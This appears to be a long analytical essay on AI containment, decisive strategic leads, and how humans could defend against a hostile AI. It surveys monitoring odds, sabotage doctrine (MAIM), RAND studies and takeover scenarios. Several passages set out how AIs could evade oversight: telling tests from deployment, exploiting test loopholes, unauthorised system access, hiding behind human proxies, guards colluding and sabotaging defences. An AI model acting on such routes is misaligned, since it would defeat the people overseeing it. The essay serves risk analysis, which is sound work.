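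The Soviet Union made this mistake during the Second World War, when it issued duplicate pages of key. American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 secret messages. The theorem was still true, but the Soviet messages no longer met its conditions. More intelligence can't overcome a provable limit like the pad's, but it can help an attacker find where people have departed from the rules the limit depends on. Tegmark and Omohundro report an obvious example, in which the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years.

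*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a verification tool that helped to ensure in 2021 that the software landing the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. The tool couldn't guarantee that every transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. By the essay's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so about four in ten would still fail with perfect software.

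People also have to state what they want to prove. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But one of the essay's readers asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, since the proof would need to describe every system the program might touch. A reader of the forum review said that nobody even knows how to define mathematically which images contain a dog, except by training a neural network and trusting the result.

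Safety is even harder to prove for living things. According to the essay, a leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, so a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people is far out of reach. A critic of the essay replied that the actual proposal is narrower, for instance a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more achievable, but it protects only against dangers somebody has listed, while the futility claim is mainly about dangers nobody has thought of.

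The laws of physics have no such loopholes, as far as anyone knows, but they rule out very little of what people fear an AI could do. For example, an AI can't send a signal faster than light. But light could circle the Earth more than seven times in a second, so this limit hardly restricts an AI that stays on the planet.

### People as part of the container

Because no proof covers everything a useful AI might do, people have to watch it and step in when necessary. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. Such a loop depends on the speed, attention and expertise of the people in it.

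Suppose reviewers look at a random 1% of an AI's actions. If a harmful plan needs only one action, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. If the plan needs 100 actions, their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Suppose also that the AI is so far ahead in its field that the reviewers recognise only one in ten of the harmful actions they see. Their chance of catching the 100-action plan then falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or just under 10%.

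Reviewers must also finish in time, since a correct verdict after a week doesn't help if the damage takes an hour. Requiring approval in advance removes that problem but slows the work, although in Luuk's simulation the better researcher still finished first. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but in experiments where a weaker system oversees a stronger one, oversight succeeds less often as the gap between them grows.

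An AI can also affect how much its overseers learn about it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, more often than before. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after a company releases a model. They also report that AI systems have become better at working on their own, which gives people fewer natural opportunities to check what the systems are doing.

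A system could have all these abilities without being a superintelligence, so the level at which containment fails depends heavily on what people allow the system to do. A system allowed to produce only proofs that a simple program can check might stay contained at almost any level of capability, provided the hardware and the checker are sound. A system that gives open-ended advice stays contained only as long as people can judge the advice or are willing to ignore it.

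An AI agent with tools and a network connection can become impossible to contain at quite a low level of capability. In 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation, well before anyone had built a general superintelligence. An escape at that level does not necessarily mean that AI has passed the crossover point, because people may still be able to recover from it.

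## When does a lead in AI become decisive over rival states and companies?

A company or government that kept its AI fully under control could still use it to overpower everyone else. Bostrom thought in 2014 that a project which reached strong superintelligence a few months before its nearest rival might have time to stop every competitor. It could then establish a *singleton*, his word for a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

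The size of the rest of the world is an obvious problem for this view. In the discussion beneath Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that a small team might only need to outmatch the world's armies, or could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that even if a team with a $1 billion budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would do about $10 trillion worth of work a year, a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought others were more likely to seize such a rich company's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he thought that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could have 90% of them before anyone reacted.

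### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could also give one project a decisive lead. He supposed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered them, because new kinds of warship kept making the old ones useless. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold on to one for several years.

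He withdrew the argument in early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year, and the leading company is a year ahead because it has 100 ideas that nobody else knows. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the company still has 100 secrets, its lead falls to about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secrets.

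Kokotajlo compares two projects that make all their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

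A simple formula shows how much this matters. If capability doubles every *D* months, and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, then

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

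If capability doubles every four months, a project with a three-month lead is 1.7 times as capable as its rival. Suppose the leader's own discoveries then raise its pace to one doubling a month, and the follower reaches that pace three months later. The lead is still three months, but the leader is now eight times as capable. If public discoveries instead speed up both projects to that pace on the same day, the leader remains 1.7 times as capable and its lead shrinks to about three weeks. *The polarity problem draft* also suggests, as a first guess, that a single AI will dominate if the first one gains power quickly compared with the delay before the next.

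The formula assumes that the follower will grow as fast as the leader did, and that nobody copies or steals anything. A rival that stole a month-old copy of the leader's model would be a month behind, which at the fast pace would cut the factor from 8 to 2. The factor also reflects relative power only if the measure of capability does. A rival with a worse model but eight times as many chips could run many more copies. TheZvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* notes that if AI could do most work, how much AI a country could run would matter about as much as its labour force does now.

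One reader asked Kokotajlo why power should depend on time rather than on ideas, and he accepted that a better model might tie it to ideas. Under that model, the leader in the shared wind case would lose nothing as its lead in time shrank, but it would gain nothing from the faster pace either.

Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible in a gradual takeoff. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. He imagines the company gaining control of the government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than by fighting the US army. AIs would probably have taken over the company first. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

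### How far ahead are the leaders?

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 suggest that the leading American companies are within a few months of one another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 73 days before Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger one, and its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis came 45 days before Alpöge's full proof. At one doubling every four months, those gaps correspond to factors of about 1.3 to 1.5. These figures are rough because the dates also depend on which problems people chose and how well they guided the AI.

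AI companies also sell access to their models to researchers at rival companies, so the company that builds a better model doesn't keep all the benefit. For example, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, used OpenAI's Codex on Navier–Stokes.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled gives some reason to expect wider gaps. If two companies started level and only one sped up by METR's factor of 1.9, the slower one would be almost 11 months behind after a year. But METR examined only Anthropic, and rivals may have sped up just as much.

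Leads between countries are harder to measure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which in DeepSeek's own tests roughly matched a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. That comparison is old, and it leaves out anything either company had not made public. It is also unclear whether China and the United States want the same thing from AI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, judged in early 2025 that China's leaders were mostly interested in specific uses of AI, and that an American project to win a race for world dominance might start that race.

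### When an economic lead feeds itself

Technological leads usually fade as rivals imitate the leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in AI would grow instead. A *decisive economic advantage* is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The leader doesn't need a new weapon to gain this advantage, and might never try to dominate anyone.

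Sytsma models two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Better AI is adopted more widely, and wider adoption provides experience that improves the AI. The leader also earns more, so it can buy more hardware and run more AI. AI may also speed up its own development, as in an intelligence explosion.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close if neither affected the other. Let *β* be how strongly wider use improves quality, and *ρ* how strongly better quality widens use. The follower catches up only if

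*a* × *b* > *β* × *ρ*

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2 a year, which makes their product 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows. When the leader's AI improves itself fast enough, the gap in quality widens on its own, so *a* is negative and the follower can't catch up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, and in 39% to 62% the leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years. In the rest, the lead kept growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. These shares varied with the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common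 but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

These percentages aren't forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the natural growth rate of the quality gap evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs, which represent self-improving AI, were all bound to diverge, and they account for 96% of the cases in which the leader became 100 times richer. More than three in four of them reached that gap, compared with about one in twenty of the other runs.

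In Sytsma's simulations, even with self-improving AI, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer than the follower, far longer than the months Bostrom had in mind. When the follower placed moderate restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of runs with it. Strong restrictions that began earlier prevented the gap in about a quarter of the runs with self-improving AI.

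Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. He also leaves out alliances, which would matter a great deal if the followers pooled their resources.

### Obstacles to decisive victory

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House that being richer or cleverer doesn't guarantee victory in a war (Weisiger 2025, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). He expects AI to make better and faster military decisions than people, but thinks both advantages are easy to overstate.

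Opponents in a war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist will often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have failed. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger argues that an AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the limits of this argument. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, however clever. Now suppose the opponent alone gets a fourth move, "well", which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Against a random player, "well" wins two games for every one it loses, a net gain of one game in three. The player can respond by choosing paper more often, and with best play on both sides the opponent's net gain falls to one game in nine. Unpredictability and adaptation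 greatly reduce the value of a new weapon but don't eliminate it, and they wouldn't help against a move that beat everything.

Weisiger sees the same adaptation in Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. An army that relied on AI would keep losing equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced the losses. He thinks AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyberattacks, but doubts that these could leave a country defenceless, partly because some critical systems have no network connection. His argument is most convincing for two advanced armies with fairly similar technology, and less so if one side's AI has also automated its factories, because faster resupply would then be part of its advantage.

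Military victory might not bring political control either. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. Mateusz adds the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact with outsiders. Modern states could easily conquer the island, but they can't impose their values on its people without doing more harm than they would find morally acceptable.

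Mateusz therefore separates the claim that AI could in theory give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could get one soon and cheaply enough to justify a race. He doubts the second claim but still thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. A state that wants willing allies faces limits that an AI indifferent to human deaths would not.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

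A country with a decisive advantage would have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would try to destroy another country's arsenal while warheads are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might change those conditions by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing defences that shoot down any missiles still launched.

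The attacker would need to be extremely reliable. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 5% (0.99^300). At 99.9% per weapon the chance rises to 74%, and at 99.99% to 97%. These figures assume that whether one weapon survives doesn't affect the odds for the others. An attack aimed at the whole command system could do much better, or fail completely.

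Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes judging each possible advantage separately. It counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

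He lists eight pathways: a strike on enemy nuclear forces, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, control of industry, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and unknown unknowns. For each, he plans to ask how plausible it is, how mature the technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long its user would need control of the AI, and what could counter it. The essay is the first part of a series and reaches no verdict on any pathway. According to the essay, a decisive advantage has to remove at least one of the conditions that make deterrence work: leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons survive, and retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way it cares about.

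The closest historical case is the American lead in nuclear weapons after 1945. One of Grace's readers thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and army in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Pimpale reports that senior American officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet arsenal grew, but Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. The lead may or may not have been large enough, but the United States did not use it that way.

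### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, writing with a former chief executive of Google and an AI entrepreneur, expects states to act before a rival's lead becomes decisive. If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Either way, other states would have reason to sabotage the project. The three call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

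They describe how a state could escalate against a rival's AI projects. It would begin by spying on AI developers, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that burying a data centre would offer little protection. Construction would take three to five times as long and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

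To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and make clear that they are ready to sabotage rivals' AI projects. It also proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences to preserve deterrence. The United States left that treaty in 2002, which suggests that states don't always stay willing to be vulnerable.

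Another difficulty is that covert sabotage can delay a project but can't deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice. But a government that thinks it has had bad luck has no reason to change its plans.

States would also have to decide which projects to attack. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency identifies 90% of those but also accuses 5% of the harmless ones. About half of its alarms would be false. Inspections would help, but a country that was three months behind might have reason to sabotage even a harmless project, since a three-month delay would erase the leader's advantage.

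The threat also has to be believable. If leaders agree with Weisiger that being first brings only limited benefits, they have little reason to risk war by bombing a nuclear power's data centre, but if they think being first is decisive, they may strike too readily. Mateusz points out that even a state which expects to win a race might attack its rival to reduce its remaining chance of losing. MAIM is designed for conflicts between states, so it offers little protection against a company that uses AI to gain control of its own government.

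Kokotajlo has since helped write *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, which he discusses on Lawfare's podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China avoid a race by being extremely open with each other about their AI research. Openness would make false alarms rarer. It would also let each side learn from the other's discoveries, which would shorten leads, so both governments would have to give up the hope of winning.

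## What could humans defend themselves with while the gap is moderate?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets aside why they would want to. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation using only the internet.

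### Hundreds of millions of copies

His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that human-level AI arrives in about 2036, takes 10^30 calculations to train and needs 10^14 calculations a second to run. With as much computing as the training took, its developer could run the AI for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. That means 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware.

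Copies can also run around the clock, so 300 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with 40-hour jobs.

One reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that once a speculative project had succeeded, at least that much more money would probably be available to run copies of the AI.

Karnofsky's estimate is far too high for the computers of the mid-2020s. The largest training runs with public estimates by the end of 2025 had used about 5 × 10^26 calculations, a two-thousandth of his figure. That many calculations would run only 160,000 copies for a year. But a leading company owns much more computing power than one training run uses. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 30% of that speed, it could run three of Karnofsky's copies, so a company with a million such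 chips could run three million.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s, enough to run some 45 million copies of the AI. The stock had been roughly tripling every year. If that continues, all the world's AI chips could run 300 million copies by late 2027, though no single developer would have enough chips to run that many.

Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run an AI is also an assumption, but not an obviously optimistic one. A language model does about two calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. With 10^14 calculations a second, a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could write about 500 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can type. In practice, chips often wait for data from memory, which would reduce the number of copies that could run.

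If Karnofsky is right, comparing one AI copy with one human expert is a poor guide to the danger, because the whole population of copies could be far more capable than any organisation people have built, even if each copy were no better than a person. Bostrom calls this collective superintelligence. There would still be a large gap, but between groups rather than individuals.

Forty-five million AI copies would be far fewer than the world's eight billion people, but they could easily outnumber the people in a particular field. About 5.5 million people work in cybersecurity worldwide, according to an industry estimate. About 1.3 million copies running non-stop would match their working hours, and about 440,000 chips could run that many copies.

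### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky's case also depends on the AIs cooperating against humanity, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Some readers questioned this, and one asked why AIs built for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's. Karnofsky replied that the answer isn't clear, but that AIs from very similar development processes could well resemble one another more than they resemble humans.

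He expects some warning signs before an attack, but doubts that people would stop it in time. In a revolution, rebels avoid hopeless isolated fights, then rise up together when they see a chance to win. A reader replied that nearly everyone would have reason to unite against an AI takeover, whereas a civil war divides people. The reader admitted that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems isn't flawless.

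### What the AIs would still need from people

Human-level AIs would start out in buildings that people own and maintain. Cutting off the electricity would be the fastest way to affect them. Data centres usually have batteries that last a few minutes and enough generator fuel for a day or two.

They would need repairs almost as urgently. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each of those had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail per year, and half would still work after seven years. An AI could therefore manage much longer without new chips than without technicians to fix the cooling and the network.

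| Dependence | How long AIs could manage without it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hours or days | Robots that run power stations and the grid |
| Repairs and cooling | Days to months | Robots as dexterous as technicians |
| New chips | Several years | An automated supply chain for chips |
| Human helpers | As long as robots can do the physical work | Robots that can do most manual jobs |

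Nobody knows when the developments in the last column will happen. Repair work in a purpose-built data centre is probably the easiest of these jobs to automate, and chipmaking the hardest. Automating all of them could take from a few years to several decades, depending on how fast robot factories can multiply.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explains why AI might become very intelligent before it becomes independent. He distinguishes bottlenecks in AI research from bottlenecks in the wider economy, such as the time it takes to build factories. In the scenario, a shortage of computing power does not hold back research for long, because better researchers use computers more efficiently. Alexander attributes about half of AI's growth since 2020 to such improvements. If he is right, people could face AIs that are far more intelligent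 than they are but still rely on human electricians.

AIs could try to get human help through payment, deception or threats. Karnofsky imagines them renting servers through human allies, so that the property looks legal and the authorities have trouble noticing anything wrong. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* calls an agent strategically superhuman if it is better than the best human groups at acting on plans in the real world. The paper predicts that such an agent would use people like pawns until it had machines to replace them.

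Karnofsky also suggests that a fairly small amount of safe property could house a huge population of AIs. That looks doubtful with current chips. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A thousand of them would draw as much power as around 1,200 American homes and run 3,000 of the AI copies he describes. A million copies would need nearly half a gigawatt, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. That much demand would be hard to hide from an electricity company. AIs could spread across many sites or disguise themselves as a normal business, and more efficient chips would help them. But a large AI population would probably still be hard to hide and would have to rely on people not realising what it was doing.

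### Fighting an AI that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice against a hostile AI that had spread around the world. He finds serious problems with each.

Humans could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with the resulting electromagnetic pulse. Buildings would shield many computers, but nobody can predict how well. The pulse could wreck the power and communications that people need to fight back, while an AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

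Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has no master switch, so a shutdown would need cooperation from companies and governments in many countries. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. A capable AI might find other routes. Even if a complete shutdown contained it, people would still have to remove it from every infected machine, without using the internet to organise the work.

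The third option is to send other AI programs after the hostile AI. One type would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. The other would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has shown that they would, and people might lose control of them too.

He concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis because one country acting alone at the last minute is unlikely to succeed. He therefore considers preventing such a crisis especially important.

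These conclusions apply to a particularly difficult case, because Vermeer assumes that the AI can already survive without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks more limited measures would probably be better where people know which sites to target. His paper therefore gives little reason to think that people would be helpless against an AI that still needed people to repair it at a few known sites.

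But humans would have to know what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, they didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it until the second round, about a week later in game time. The agents' motives remained unknown. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, since allies and rivals would respond very differently to an AI accident than to an act of war. A hostile AI could exploit this by making its attack look like a foreign government's.

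### Defeat and extinction

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND also studied whether AI could kill every human. Their hypothesis, he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against three dangers, asking only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

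- *Nuclear war* would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too widely dispersed, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.
- *Engineered diseases* could plausibly cause extinction. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
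- *Climate change* from carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get industry to produce them on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, get help from people while hiding its actions, and keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

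Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, replied that an AI which had taken control would have no reason to hurry. It could have some people build weapons under a pretext, or order some to kill others, and it could search for survivors for as long as it liked. This is a good objection to treating isolated communities as a lasting defence, but it doesn't explain how the AI would take control in the first place.

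Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that each needs its own evidence, because a disaster can be enormous without being permanent. They add that people could lose control of AI that doesn't surpass them in every field, if it is widespread enough or connected to important decisions. An AI could therefore defeat humanity by doing much less than RAND's scenarios require. Eight hundred thousand survivors might be enough to preserve the species, but they might never regain control of the world.

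### Would defence stand still?

In the worse of AI 2027's two endings, people let AIs run much of the economy and the armed forces without knowing that the AIs' goals differ from their own. By 2030 the AIs have enough robots to do without people, and they kill people with engineered diseases.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenges this ending. He objects that the scenario implicitly lets the leading AI's abilities rise rapidly while everyone else's barely change (quoted in Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout*). He thinks defenders would also have much better technology by then, which they could use to detect new diseases early, strengthen people's immunity and secure their computers. He examines biological attacks, hacking and persuasion, and regards none of them as a sure way for an AI to win.

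Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, agreed that slower progress would leave more time to develop defensive technology. He also challenged Buterin to write a scenario showing how people would win. This is a fair request, because a defence has to arrive in time and work alongside the others, and writing out the events in order makes it easier to see where it might fail.

Another critic pointed out that in AI 2027, the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people rely on those AIs to develop defences. If a vaccine or security program would prevent the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a bad version.

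Buterin's argument therefore works best where defenders have capable AIs that the attacker doesn't control. Some defences, such as air filters and stocks of protective equipment, don't require such AIs. If people put them in place before AI became dangerous, they would keep working whatever the AIs' goals were. They wouldn't stop every attack, but governments can build and test them with technology they already understand.

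### Weaker AIs on the human side

People could have much more computing power than an AI that had escaped. If the AI ran on a thousand stolen chips and defenders had a million, the defenders could run about a thousand times as many copies of a similar system. Greater resources can compensate for less skill, as in chess games where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. Vermeer thinks an advantage in computing power might also make up for the restrictions that people place on their own AI.

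How much it helps to have more guards depends on the task. A thousand guards can divide up a large program and search each part for security flaws, and they can start before the attacker does. But if a flaw is too subtle for any of them to recognise, adding more won't help. Defenders also usually have to stay within the law and avoid damaging the systems they protect, while a hostile AI doesn't.

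Vermeer warns that an AI independent enough to defeat a hostile one might be too independent to control. AI 2027 points out that a hostile AI could have the same problem with its own successors. If it couldn't make a more capable system share its goals, building one would be dangerous for it too, so it might choose to stay at its current level for a while. That would make it easier for people's AIs to keep up.

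The human side's AIs could also fall behind. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative strength stays the same, but if the growth rate rises as they improve, a small lead widens. Suppose a hostile AI is 1.5 times as capable as a trusted one, and each AI's growth rate is proportional to its capability. If the trusted AI starts out growing at 100% a year, its capability will double in six months, while the hostile AI's will quadruple. The hostile AI will then be three times as capable as the trusted one. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, which its owner uses to make further discoveries before anyone else.

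Making an AI trustworthy could cause some of this delay. One participant in a discussion of Buterin's essay expected the extra safety work to set a company back by more than three months. Another thought a six-month delay would be acceptable because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. A six-month delay would leave the trusted AI about a third as capable as the leader if capability doubled every four months, but only one sixty-fourth as capable if it doubled every month. The second participant's argument is reasonable at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the trusted AI might be unable to recognise what the infrastructure was for.

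### If the guards collude

Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AIs would protect people if the AIs preferred to cooperate with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs relative to that of the humans. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in which two AIs secretly agree to share the universe.

Suppose ten AI guards check every important action, and each has a 10% chance of colluding with a hostile AI. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten would collude is one in ten billion. If all ten are copies of one model, the probability is close to 10%, because whatever makes one collude probably affects the rest. Using guards from different companies should help, but it wouldn't make them fully independent, since companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

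If a single honest guard is enough to raise the alarm, adding guards also adds false alarms. If each of ten independent guards wrongly objects to 1% of harmless actions, at least one will object to almost 10% of them. People would have to investigate all those alarms or learn to ignore some. They could test the guards by sending them fake offers to collude, but a guard clever enough to recognise a fake could reject it and still accept a real one.

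People also have to decide which AI to believe. If two systems accuse each other of deception, people might ask each to point out errors in the other's argument. One participant in the same discussion thought that above some level of capability, people would probably be unable to tell which side was right. Another agreed that this was plausible but questioned whether it was probable. It could depend on the subject, because people can check an accusation about a missing payment much more easily than one about a neural network's hidden goals.

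### Where each defence fails

A single measure of intelligence can't show when these defences would fail, because each depends on a different ability:

| Defence | When it would probably fail |
|---|---|
| Human review | When the AI's work becomes too fast or too difficult for reviewers, possibly below human level in other fields |
| Shutting down known data centres | When the AI can copy itself to unknown sites and keep running there, perhaps at the level of a good team of human hackers |
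| Shutting down the internet | When separate copies can carry on alone or build their own connections, perhaps at the level of expert network engineers |
| AI guards | When the AI can devise attacks that none of them recognise, or at any level if all of them collude |
| Refusing to work for the AI | When the AI is strategically superhuman and can keep people divided, or when robots can replace them |
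| Withholding chips | When machines can make every part of a chip factory, and its supplies, without people |

These levels are estimates, and better preparation would raise some of them. For instance, if companies kept accurate records of where their AI chips were, an escaped AI would need more skill to find a safe place to run. Such preparations matter most in the range that Carlsmith describes, where AI can help a great deal with defence but cannot yet overpower people.

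The fastest defences are among the first to fail. Cutting the power stops a data centre within days at most, but an AI as skilled as a good hacking team might already have copies elsewhere. Humans might still be able to withhold new chips long after that, but if existing chips last around seven years, an AI with enough of them would weaken slowly. If a government waited until the quick measures had failed, the AI might be able to build its own chip factories before its old chips wore out.
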